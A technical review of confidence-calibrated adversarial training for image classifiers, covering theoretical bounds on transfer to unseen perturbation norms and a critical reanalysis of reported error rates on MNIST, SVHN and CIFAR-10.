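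| Training attacks | Accuracy under L-infinity | Accuracy under L1 | Accuracy under the worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The more damaging of the two for each image | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

In the artificial problem, the two accuracies can't add up to more than 100%, but the last network's add up to 128%. There is still a trade-off, though a smaller one. If robustness to one attack didn't reduce robustness to the other, a single network could have reached 66.2% accuracy under the worse of the two, about five points more than the network trained on both attacks did. That network was 100% accurate on its training images, so the drop in accuracy appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that it may have memorised more because it didn't learn features that resist both attacks.

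The conflict between L-infinity and L1 robustness is too small to explain the poor transfer from L-infinity to L1. In Croce and Hein's 2021 experiment, the brief fine-tuning raised L1 accuracy from 7.7% to 48.7% and lowered L-infinity accuracy only from 48.1% to 44.3%. CIFAR-10 must therefore contain features that resist both attacks to a useful degree, but L-infinity training alone does not make the network rely on them.

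### What the objective leaves open

The adversarial training objective has no term for images outside the budget, so two networks that behave identically inside it have the same loss, even if one performs very badly just outside it. The simplest way to lower the loss may therefore be a rule that works only up to the training budget.

Tramèr and Boneh found such a rule in an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at a budget of 0.3. Only three filters in its first layer had much effect. Two of them output zero until a pixel's brightness passes about 0.3, and the third until it passes about 0.7. An attacker within the budget can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filters remove the change. At a budget of 0.4, the change can pass through the first two filters. Similar filters could explain why the MNIST networks that Chen and colleagues tested fell from at least 84.7% accuracy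 at a budget of 0.3 to 0% at 0.4, although Tramèr and Boneh examined a different network.

The filters also weaken attacks that follow gradients. A small change to a black pixel has no effect on a filter that outputs zero, so the gradient does not show that a larger change would work. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on a network of the same design that they trained, also at a budget of 0.3. Under L2 attacks of size 2, its accuracy was 78.1% against PGD but only 14.0% against an attack that uses no gradients.

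If the missing part of the objective causes the failure, training over a range of budgets should help. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) supports this for a single norm. It compares one CIFAR-10 network, trained on many budgets and given the assumed budget as an extra input, with separate networks that were each trained on one budget. The separate networks lost much of their accuracy when the attack's budget differed from the one they were trained on, and the shared network did better in every comparison.

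Stutz and colleagues hypothesize, more specifically, that the high confidence adversarial training requires causes the failure. To stay confident beyond the edge of the cube, the network would have to give the same answer at ever greater distances. But a large enough ball around any image contains images of other classes, so the answer has to change somewhere. Training doesn't determine where, and the network may switch to a confident wrong answer just beyond the edge.

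Low confidence is easier to extend to unseen inputs because a network can give every class the same probability in the empty regions between images and be confident only near real examples. Stutz and colleagues gradually blended an MNIST "2" into a "7". An adversarially trained network stayed highly confident on nearly all the blends, including ones that resembled neither digit, whereas a CCAT network's confidence soon fell. They also proved a version of the argument for a problem with only two points.

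The networks failed on MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.4, which is too small to change one clean digit into a clean digit of another class. Two such digits almost always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, which puts them about 1.0 apart. The impossibility of extending high confidence indefinitely therefore doesn't explain why the networks failed at such a small budget.

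An experiment to separate this hypothesis from the geometric account would have to keep the perturbed training images fixed and change only the confidence the network learns to give them. It could train three networks to assign the true class a probability of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, then count each network's errors on inputs outside the cube without rejecting any inputs. The errors should fall as the target probability falls if high confidence causes the failure, but stay about the same if only the coverage of the cube matters.

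The published comparison between CCAT and adversarial training comes close to this experiment. Both methods used training attacks from the same cube, and both could reject inputs at test time. On SVHN, the error under L2 attacks of size 2 was 99.4% for adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images, and 29.0% for CCAT. The labels used inside the cube therefore affect behaviour outside it, which coverage alone would not predict. But on CIFAR-10, with the L-infinity budget doubled to 0.06, the errors were almost the same, at 93.7% for adversarial training and 92.4% for CCAT. This is the case where the hypothesis applies most directly.

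The two methods also used different attacks during training, and with the threshold, low confidence counts as a success. Without the threshold, a CCAT network scored 0% in three norms in Scionis and colleagues' tests. The comparison shows that low confidence can extend beyond the training budget, but not whether high confidence caused the original mistakes. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that would settle this.

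### Bounds based on how far the outputs move

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal asked when a low loss under the training attack guarantees a low loss under a stronger one. Let $S$ be the training threat model and $T$ a larger one that contains it. The network first computes a list of features $h(x)$, and a final classifier turns them into an answer. The variation of the features is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

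$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2)\rVert_2.$$

If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst-case losses under the two threat models, then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

Here $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs, and $\sigma$ limits how fast the outputs can change with the features. The clean image belongs to both threat models, so the loss under $S$ is at least the clean loss. The loss under $T$ therefore exceeds the loss under $S$ by at most the increase from the clean image to the worst image in $T$, which is limited by how far the features can move.

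The bound can be too weak to be useful. If the features are the final class scores, $\sigma$ is 1, and $\rho$ is √2 for cross-entropy. A variation of 1 then allows the loss to rise by 1.41, enough to lower the probability of the true class from 0.8 to about 0.2.

A defender also can't measure variation under an unanticipated attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore looked for a function that bounds $V(h,T)$ using $V(h,S)$, which the defender can measure. No such function exists in general if $S$ contains only the clean image, as in ordinary training, because the variation under $S$ is then zero for every network while the variation under $T$ can be large. Ordinary training therefore provides no guarantee.

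For linear features, they proved that a suitable function exists between norm-bounded threat models and that it is a straight line. That line can be steep. A feature that reads a single colour value can vary by 0.06 within an L-infinity budget of 0.03. Without the limits on brightness, it can vary by 4 within an L2 budget of 2, about 67 times as much. The L2 ball of radius 2 also has about 67 times the radius of the largest L2 ball that fits inside the L-infinity cube.

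Measurements on neural networks were more encouraging. Across 315 snapshots of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a line with a fairly small slope limited the variation under larger threat models, such as an L-infinity budget of 16/255. But the theorem requires the limit to hold for every network that training could produce, and the researchers say it is unclear whether such a limit exists for neural networks. They also say the bounds can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under unseen attacks.

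There is some evidence that variation itself matters. Penalising it during L2 training, with the training budget unchanged, raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under small spatial warps from 0.8% to 34.4%. This gain is hard to explain by the shape of the training ball alone.

The 2022 theorem requires the unseen threat model to contain the training one, which is often false when the norm changes. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, removed this condition. For any two attacks $A$ and $B$, where $A$ causes the larger loss, and $n$ sampled images, they showed that with probability at least $1-q$

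$$L_A(h) - L_B(h) \le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(D_A(x_i) + D_B(x_i)\big) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/q)}{2n}}.$$

$D_A(x_i)$ and $D_B(x_i)$ are the greatest distances that each attack can move the class scores of image $x_i$. $M_1$ is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the scores, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 images, $M_2$ = 1 and $q$ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.014, so whether the bound is useful depends on the distances.

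The theorem requires a loss with a fixed maximum and a limited rate of change, and neither of the usual losses has both without a further restriction. The error-counting loss is at most 1, but it jumps between 0 and 1, so no finite $M_1$ limits its rate of change. Cross-entropy changes smoothly but has no fixed maximum. Training can shrink the distance for a known attack, but the distance for the unseen attack stays in the formula and may remain large.

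Both results give conditions under which robustness must carry over, but they don't prove that it fails elsewhere. If the outputs move little, the loss can't rise much. The loss may also stay low when the outputs move a lot, because the scores can change greatly while the true class stays ahead.

For language models, *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) bounds the error when the attacker has a larger budget at test time than in training but makes the same kind of change. In a simplified linear model, the attacker may alter $M_{\text{train}}$ examples in the prompt during training and $M_{\text{test}}$ at test time. The bound depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, which is the same for 10 altered examples in training and 100 at test time as for 20 in training and 400 at test time. Because both budgets count the same kind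 of alteration, the result does not directly apply when the attack's norm changes.

### Learning when the threat model is unknown

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied what a learner can achieve without knowing the threat model but with access to an attacker. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example. A perfect attacker either confirms that no allowed change to the example fools the classifier or returns one that does.

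The simplest algorithm from Montasser and colleagues goes through the training examples, corrects the classifier whenever the attacker finds a mistake, and stops after a full pass without one. It works if the set of candidate classifiers is "online learnable". This means that some learner makes only a limited number of mistakes when examples arrive one at a time in the worst possible order, provided that one candidate labels them all correctly. The smallest such limit is the Littlestone dimension. Montasser and colleagues showed that robust learning with a perfect attacker is possible for every threat model if and only if this dimension is finite.

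A threshold classifier calls a number positive if it is above some cut-off. If there are a million possible cut-offs, a learner can halve the remaining candidates after each mistake, so it makes at most about 20 mistakes. If the cut-off can be any real number, the number of mistakes has no limit, because the next example can always fall between the remaining candidates.

In the example with a million cut-offs, Montasser and colleagues constructed threat models for which any learner must query the attacker about 10 times, even if it knows the distribution of clean examples perfectly. A robust classifier exists in each case, but the learner can't identify it from clean data alone. The same construction applies to a deployed classifier that learns from each successful attack. In the worst case, the attacker succeeds about 10 times before the learner finds the right cut-off.

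For neural networks, the corresponding upper limit is too large to be useful. A network with 4.3 million weights, the size Stutz and colleagues reported for CCAT, has about 138 million bits at 32 bits per weight. The halving argument therefore limits successful attacks only to about 138 million, even with just two classes and a perfectly robust network among the candidates.

L-infinity adversarial training makes no queries about L1 changes, warps or repainted borders. The lower bound implies that, without such queries, no learning method can guarantee robustness to an arbitrary unseen threat model. Any guarantee has to assume some connection between the training attack and the unseen one, such as a limit on how much further the unseen attack can move the features.

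## How confidence-calibrated adversarial training works

CCAT trains a network to have low confidence on attacked images, but only those within the L-infinity budget. Stutz and colleagues expect confidence to stay low outside that budget, which would allow unseen attacks to be rejected too. Whether it does depends on how neural networks extrapolate.

### A training step

CCAT differs from standard adversarial training in what the attack searches for and in the label the network learns for the attacked image. A training step on 100 images works as follows.

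1. Draw 100 labelled images and leave 50 of them unchanged.
2. Attack each of the other 50, looking within the L-infinity budget for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest probability.
3. Measure the L-infinity size of each perturbation found.
4. Compute a target probability for every class. The larger the perturbation, the closer the targets are to uniform.
5. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on all 100 images, using the ordinary labels for the clean half and the computed targets for the attacked half.

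The clean half trains the network to classify images. If the network trained only on images with uniform targets, it could reach the lowest possible loss by giving every class the same probability on every image.

In symbols, the attack in step 2 looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x+\delta),$$

where $f_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $y$ is the true class. Standard PGD lowers the probability of the true class instead, and the two goals can favour different images. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class at 0.02 and gives two wrong classes 0.49 each, while another leaves the true class at 0.10 and gives a single wrong class 0.90. Standard PGD prefers the first, because its cross-entropy is 3.9 and the second's is only 2.3. But a threshold of 0.6 rejects the first image and accepts the second. CCAT's attack prefers the second, which is the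 one that would fool the complete system.

The attack takes 40 steps and discards any step that doesn't raise the wrong class's probability. It starts either from the clean image or from a random perturbation whose size is drawn uniformly from 0 to $\epsilon$. The final perturbation can therefore have any size in that range, including 0, so CCAT needs a target for every size.

### The target label

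The target is a weighted average of the true label and the uniform distribution:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{one-hot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here one-hot$(y)$ is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\rho$ controls how quickly the weight $\lambda$ falls. Stutz and colleagues used $\rho = 10$ in their main experiments.

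Suppose there are ten classes, the budget is 0.03 and the attack finds a perturbation of size 0.003. This is a tenth of the budget, so $\lambda$ is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$. The true class gets a target of 0.349 + 0.651/10 ≈ 0.414, and each of the other nine gets about 0.065. At a size of 0.015, $\lambda$ is $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$, and the target is almost uniform. The table compares these targets with those for $\rho$ = 1, where $\lambda$ decreases linearly with the perturbation size.

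| Size of perturbation | Target for the true class, $\rho$ = 1 | Target for the true class, $\rho$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.970 | 0.741 |
| 0.003 | 0.910 | 0.414 |
| 0.006 | 0.820 | 0.197 |
| 0.015 | 0.550 | 0.101 |
| 0.03 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With $\rho$ = 10, the target for the true class drops below a threshold of 0.6 at a perturbation size of about 0.0017, which is less than half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, compared with about 0.013 for $\rho$ = 1. Training with $\rho$ = 10 therefore teaches the network to be unsure about almost every attacked image, including many that it could have learned to classify. This helps explain why the CCAT network on SVHN misclassified 91.0% of attacked images without a threshold. The low targets apply only to perturbations that the attack finds, so a CCAT network doesn't have to reject an image with random noise of the same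 size.

A uniform target penalizes confidence in any class, including the correct one. With ten classes, the cross-entropy is lowest, at 2.30, when the network gives every class a probability of 0.1. If it gives one class 0.9 and splits the rest equally, the cross-entropy is 4.06.

The target falls steeply so that it is nearly flat by the edge of the budget. With $\rho$ = 10, it is almost constant from half the budget outwards, so the network learns a flat, uniform output there, and Stutz and colleagues argue that nothing in training pushes the network to change this output farther out. With $\rho$ = 1, the true class's target is still falling at the edge, from 0.19 at a size of 0.027 to 0.10 at 0.03. If the network continued this trend beyond the budget, the true class's probability would soon drop below 0.1 and those of the wrong classes would rise.

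### How much the steepness matters

The supplement to the CCAT paper compares seven values of $\rho$. The table gives the confidence-thresholded robust error (lower is better) under L-infinity attacks of size 0.03, the size used in training. The last two rows show networks trained on attacked images with the ordinary labels. All networks could reject inputs.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
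| CCAT, $\rho$ = 1 | 43.0% | 72.4% |
| CCAT, $\rho$ = 2 | 44.2% | 70.6% |
| CCAT, $\rho$ = 4 | 35.8% | 66.3% |
| CCAT, $\rho$ = 6 | 32.8% | 69.8% |
| CCAT, $\rho$ = 8 | 42.3% | 65.3% |
| CCAT, $\rho$ = 10 | 38.5% | 63.0% |
| CCAT, $\rho$ = 12 | 36.3% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial training, standard attack | 54.9% | 60.9% |
| Adversarial training, CCAT's attack | 52.5% | 61.5% |

On CIFAR-10, a steeper fall generally lowered the error, by about nine points from $\rho$ = 1 to $\rho$ = 10. The SVHN results are too uneven to show which value is best, because the error rose by 9.5 points between $\rho$ = 6 and $\rho$ = 8, then fell again. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error is only about 1.5 points, so the jump probably reflects differences between training runs or in how well the attack searched.

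These results also don't test the main reason for the steep fall, because every attack stayed within the training budget. Stutz and colleagues kept $\rho$ = 10 on SVHN, despite the better result at 6. They write that 10 generalised better to unseen attacks, but they give no figures. If they compared values of $\rho$ on those attacks, the attacks had some influence on the network's design even though it never trained on them.

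The last row helps separate the effects of CCAT's two changes. Switching to CCAT's attack while keeping the ordinary labels lowered the SVHN error by only 2.4 points. Changing the labels as well lowered it by another 14 points at $\rho$ = 10, so most of the gain on SVHN came from the labels. On CIFAR-10, neither change helped within the training budget.

### Label smoothing and an abstain class

CCAT's target resembles label smoothing, a common way of making networks less overconfident. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) describes label smoothing as moving each label part of the way towards the uniform distribution. With ten classes and a fixed smoothing weight of 0.1, the true class gets a target of 0.91 on every image. A confidence threshold can separate clean images from attacked ones only if their confidence differs, but a fixed weight gives both the same target.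 CCAT keeps the true-class target at 1 for clean images and lowers it to as little as 0.1 for attacked ones.

*CAT* (2020), concurrent work that combined label smoothing with adversarial training, smooths the label more for images that it trains with a larger perturbation budget. Stutz and colleagues describe its smoothing weight as fixed too, which is not quite right because the weight varies with each image's budget. But the weight doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation found, so *CAT* doesn't specify how confidence should fall within that budget. Label smoothing has a mixed record as a defence. According to *Soften to Defend* (2024), adding it directly to adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, especially against strong perturbations.

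AutoLabel, a later method from *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), also lowers the target for the true class as images get farther from the originals, but it learns how much to lower it. It groups altered training images by how strongly they were altered. After each pass over the training data, it alters held-out images to the same degree and compares the network's average confidence on them with its accuracy. It lowers the target if the network is overconfident and raises it otherwise, but never sets it below the measured accuracy. If the network classifies 60% of the held-out images correctly at some perturbation budget, the target is therefore at least 0.6, whereas CCAT's target at the edge of the budget is 0.1 regardless of the network's accuracy.

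The name "confidence-calibrated" is misleading. Calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. CCAT sets its targets for attacked images with a formula that doesn't depend on accuracy.

A network can also have an extra output for abstaining, as Laidlaw and Feizi proposed in *Playing it Safe* (2019). Their loss on attacked images is low if either the true class or the abstain class has a high probability, so the network can still answer when it is able to. CCAT needs no extra output, but near the edge of the budget its loss penalises a confident correct answer as much as a confident wrong one.

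### The two-point example

Stutz and colleagues support the method with a proposition about a dataset whose examples all lie at two points on a line, 0 and $\epsilon$. Suppose 70% of the examples are at 0 and belong to class A, and 30% are at $\epsilon$ and belong to class B. A classifier could label both points correctly, but an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can move either point onto the other.

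Adversarial training fails on this problem. For every example, it uses the loss on the worse of the network's two outputs, so the loss is lowest when both outputs are the same, with a probability of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The classifier then predicts A everywhere and misclassifies 30% of the clean data. Training on half clean and half attacked examples has the same solution. In general, if a share $p_0$ of the data is at 0, the error is the smaller of $p_0$ and $1-p_0$.

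CCAT can label both points correctly. Its attack on an example at 0 looks for the place where B is most probable, which is $\epsilon$. The network therefore trains at $\epsilon$ on two groups:

- clean examples of B, with a weight of 0.3;
- attacked examples of A, with a weight of 0.7 and a target that depends on $\lambda(\epsilon)$.

If $\lambda(\epsilon)$ is 0, the attacked examples have a target of one half for each class and contribute 0.35 to each. B then totals 0.65 and A totals 0.35, so the network correctly predicts B. At the point 0, the same calculation gives A 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, so the network now classifies both clean points correctly.

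The attacked examples must not keep too much of their original label. If $\lambda(\epsilon)$ were 0.5, their target would be 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. B would then total only 0.475 at $\epsilon$, and the network would answer A. CCAT makes no clean errors in this example if $\lambda(\epsilon)$ is below 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. For other proportions, the condition is

$$\lambda(\epsilon) < \min\Big\{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}, \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\Big\}.$$

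CCAT's own formula always meets it, since $\lambda$ is 0 at a distance of $\epsilon$.

CCAT isn't robust in the example above, although Stutz and colleagues present it as a case where CCAT is both accurate and robust. The proof covers only accuracy on clean points. An attacker who moves an example from 0 to $\epsilon$ gets the answer B with confidence 0.65, and one who moves an example from $\epsilon$ to 0 gets A with confidence 0.85. Any threshold that accepts both clean points also accepts both attacks, so every example can be attacked successfully. Adversarial training, which always answers A, is wrong on only 30% of the examples under attack. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would stop the attack on the examples at 0, but would also reject every clean example of B.

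The proposition therefore doesn't cover unseen attacks, and the conflict it describes may be rare in images. MNIST digits of different classes are usually about 1.0 apart, more than three times the training budget. CCAT did achieve better clean accuracy on real data, with a clean error without a threshold of between 9.2% and 10.1% in the comparison of $\rho$ values on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training. A simpler explanation may be that a CCAT network doesn't have to classify attacked images correctly, so it can fit the clean ones more closely.

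### Low confidence outside the budget

The formula for $\lambda$ assigns a uniform target to every perturbation of size $\epsilon$ or more. But the training attack is limited to perturbations of size $\epsilon$, so the network never trains on larger ones. Stutz and colleagues argue that confidence should stay low there anyway, because a uniform output is a sensible default away from real examples and because, once the network has learned that output, the loss does not push the network away from it.

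The argument about incentives is weak on its own. Like the loss in standard adversarial training, CCAT's loss has no term for images outside the budget, so it doesn't reward the network for keeping its output uniform there. CCAT's advantage has to come from the way networks tend to extrapolate.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), which predates CCAT and shares one of its authors, studies networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). These units replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Most image classifiers of the time, including CCAT's ResNet-20, used them. The paper proves that for almost any input $x$ and any confidence below 100%, multiplying $x$ by a large enough number $\alpha$ produces an input on which the network exceeds that confidence.

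The proof follows a straight line outwards from the origin. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and its class scores are linear within each one. Because the regions are convex, the line can't return to one it has left, so it eventually stays in a single region for good. In that region, the score of class $k$ is

$$g_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k,$$

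where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. Unless two classes have identical $v_k$, one score almost always grows faster than the rest. Suppose it leads nine equal rivals by $0.2\alpha$. The confidence is then $1/(1+9e^{-0.2\alpha})$, which is 45% at $\alpha$ = 10, 98% at $\alpha$ = 30 and 99.96% at $\alpha$ = 50.

For its output to stay uniform however far an input moves from the data, a network would need the same $v_k$ for every class in each of these outermost regions. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having even two identical $v_k$ in such a region, and they know of no way to make them all equal. The problem comes from the architecture. They also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training points, approach a uniform output far from the data.

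The linear regions also limit the argument from flatness. If a CCAT network's output is exactly uniform in a small neighbourhood within one region, it is uniform across that whole region, including any part outside the training budget. Once the input enters another region, the scores can start to differ.

### The effect of the pixel range

The theorem relies on inputs being arbitrarily large, but image values lie between 0 and 1. Two images can therefore differ by at most 1.0 in the L-infinity norm, which is about 33 times the training budget on CIFAR-10 and just over 3 times the budget on MNIST. CCAT's low confidence only has to extend this far, so the theorem doesn't rule out CCAT working for every valid image.

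High confidence is not mathematically certain within this pixel range, but ordinary networks are still often overconfident there. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing amounts until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on SVHN, large enough to push most pixel values above 1. They then clipped the values back into the valid range, which left most of each image fully bright. Across four datasets, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

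Training can reduce this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, with and without an attack that searched around each image for higher confidence. When training included the attack, the share of clipped images above 95% confidence fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. On SVHN it was still 50.2%.

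The comparison between the two versions is the most relevant to CCAT. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. For attacked noise, the search could change each value by up to 0.3.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Uniform targets on noise | Uniform targets on attacked noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Attacked noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
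| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

When trained without an attack, the network learned to assign the lowest possible confidence to noise, but a search near the noise images still found images that it classified with almost full confidence. Training with the attack prevented this within the same search distance, even though the test attack took 200 steps and the training attack only 40.

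The last two rows give mixed evidence on whether low confidence carries over to inputs farther away. Training on attacked noise lowered the network's average confidence on attacked photographs to 0.633, although it had never trained on attacked photographs. This supports the idea that low confidence can carry over to a different kind of attack. But the same network was as confident as an ordinary one on photographs from CIFAR-100.

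Later work partly supports the idea that a uniform output is a natural default. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often moves towards the best answer it could give without seeing the input. When all classes are equally common, that answer is the uniform distribution. They observed this on eight datasets and traced it to the network's internal signals, which shrink on unfamiliar inputs until its constant terms dominate the output.

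Attacked images were one of the exceptions. MNIST digits perturbed with a single-step attack produced larger internal signals than clean digits, and outputs farther from uniform. The tendency also can't explain CCAT's advantage by itself, because the best constant answer is the same for CCAT and ordinary training when the classes are equally common. At most, it suggests that a CCAT network should be unsure about unfamiliar inputs that no attacker has optimised.

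The direct evidence for CCAT itself is a set of plots. Stutz and colleagues attacked the first ten test images from SVHN and the first five from CIFAR-10 within the budget of 0.03, then kept moving each image in the same direction beyond it. Adversarially trained networks stayed highly confident throughout and often switched to a wrong class just beyond the budget. CCAT networks' predictions usually became almost uniform after a small change and remained so beyond the budget. The plots show that low confidence can persist along a direction found within the budget, but an attacker with a larger budget or a different norm would search for a new direction, where confidence could be much higher.

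## The original experiments on unseen attacks

In the main experiments of the CCAT paper, the attacker ran a new search for each norm and budget, looking for wrong answers that pass the threshold. Stutz and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training on attacked images only (AT-100%), adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images (AT-50%), and CCAT. The training attacks stayed within an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets. AT-50% is the fairest comparison for CCAT because both train on the same mix of clean and attacked images.

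All the networks, including the ordinary ones, could reject inputs at test time. Stutz and colleagues set each network's confidence threshold at a 99% true positive rate (TPR) on the last 1,000 test images and attacked the first 1,000.

Two of the attacks follow the network's gradients. PGD-CE is the standard PGD attack. PGD-Conf searches for a confident wrong answer, as CCAT's training attack does, but takes 1,000 steps instead of 40. The other attacks are black-box, meaning they use only the network's outputs. One of them estimates the gradient from many queries, another shifts single pixels by the full budget, and another tries 5,000 random perturbations. The paper reports seven attacks per norm, but only six of those it lists apply to L1.

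Stutz and colleagues ran most attacks several times from different starting points, for a total of 84 runs per image for L-infinity. For each image, they kept the result with the highest confidence in a wrong class, so one successful run was enough to count against the network.

### The error measure

The ordinary error under attack has no place for rejected inputs, so Stutz and colleagues defined a confidence-thresholded robust error:

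$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\big|\{n:\ \text{some }\delta\in\mathcal{S}\text{ gives }f(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n\text{ and }c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\}\big|}{\big|\{n:\ \text{some }\delta\in\mathcal{S}\text{ gives }c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\}\big|}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, $f(x)$ is the predicted class, $c(x)$ is the confidence, and the vertical bars denote the number of test images in each set. The numerator is the number of images for which some allowed change produces a wrong answer that passes the threshold, and the denominator is the number for which some allowed change produces any answer that passes it.

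The allowed changes also include leaving the image as it is. About 99% of the correctly classified clean images pass the threshold unchanged, so a defence can't remove them from the denominator by rejecting every attacked version of them.

Suppose a network sees 100 test images:

- It classifies 90 correctly with enough confidence to pass. The attack turns 30 of these into confident mistakes.
- It classifies 1 correctly but rejects it, and the attack finds no version that passes.
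- It misclassifies 5 with enough confidence to pass.
- It misclassifies and rejects 4. The attack raises the confidence of 1 of these above the threshold.

The numerator is 30 + 5 + 1 = 36 and the denominator is 90 + 5 + 1 = 96, so the error is 37.5%. The attacker needed no perturbation for 5 of the 36 mistakes. A related measure, robust accuracy with detection, divides by all 100 images instead. If the threshold is zero, every image passes and the error formula gives the ordinary error under attack.

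Stutz and colleagues computed the error from the clean version of each image and the worst version that the attacks found. If the attacks miss a successful perturbation, the measured error is too low.

### CCAT against adversarial training

The table gives the robust error in per cent, so lower is better. The row for distal examples gives the share that the network accepted, and the last row gives the error on clean images without a threshold.

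| Attack | MNIST, AT-50% | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, AT-50% | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT-50% | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, training budget | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| L-infinity, larger budget | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1 | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| L0 | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
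| Adversarial frames | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |
| Distal examples | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| None (clean error) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 16.6 | 10.1 |

CCAT had the lower measured error in every row on SVHN and against nearly all the unseen attacks on the other two datasets. AT-50% could also reject inputs, but this barely helped it against L2 and L1 attacks on SVHN and CIFAR-10, which could make it give a confident wrong answer on more than 98% of the images.

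CCAT did worse than AT-50% against the attack both had trained on, by about 6 points on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the L-infinity budget was doubled on CIFAR-10, CCAT led AT-50% by 1.3 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images, and AT-100% did slightly better than both, with an error of 90.3%. AT-100% also had a slightly lower error than CCAT against L0 attacks on MNIST, at 13.9%.

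CCAT's result at the doubled budget on CIFAR-10 looks worse after separating the attack's successes from the network's mistakes on clean images. Images that the network classified correctly before the attack account for 83.9 points of CCAT's 92.4% error, but only 78.6 points of AT-50%'s 93.7%. The attack fooled CCAT more often, and CCAT's total error is similar only because it makes fewer mistakes on clean images.

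Differences in the threshold may explain why CCAT did so much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The threshold must be low enough to accept 99% of the correctly classified clean images, including those the network is unsure about. This gave CCAT a threshold of 0.85 on MNIST, 0.60 on SVHN and only 0.40 on CIFAR-10. An attack on CIFAR-10 can therefore succeed even if the network has only 41% confidence in the wrong class.

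A real attacker could also pick whichever unseen attack works best on each image. Stutz and colleagues combined the unseen attacks in this way, and CCAT's error rose to 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10. AT-50%'s error was at least 99.2% on all three datasets. Without the doubled L-infinity budget, CCAT's combined error on CIFAR-10 was 77.6%.

Stutz and colleagues write that CCAT's clean error with the threshold is no higher than that of ordinary training on all three datasets. For CIFAR-10, the paper's main results support this, with 6.7% for CCAT and 7.4% for ordinary training, but the supplement lists 8.7% for CCAT, which would contradict it.

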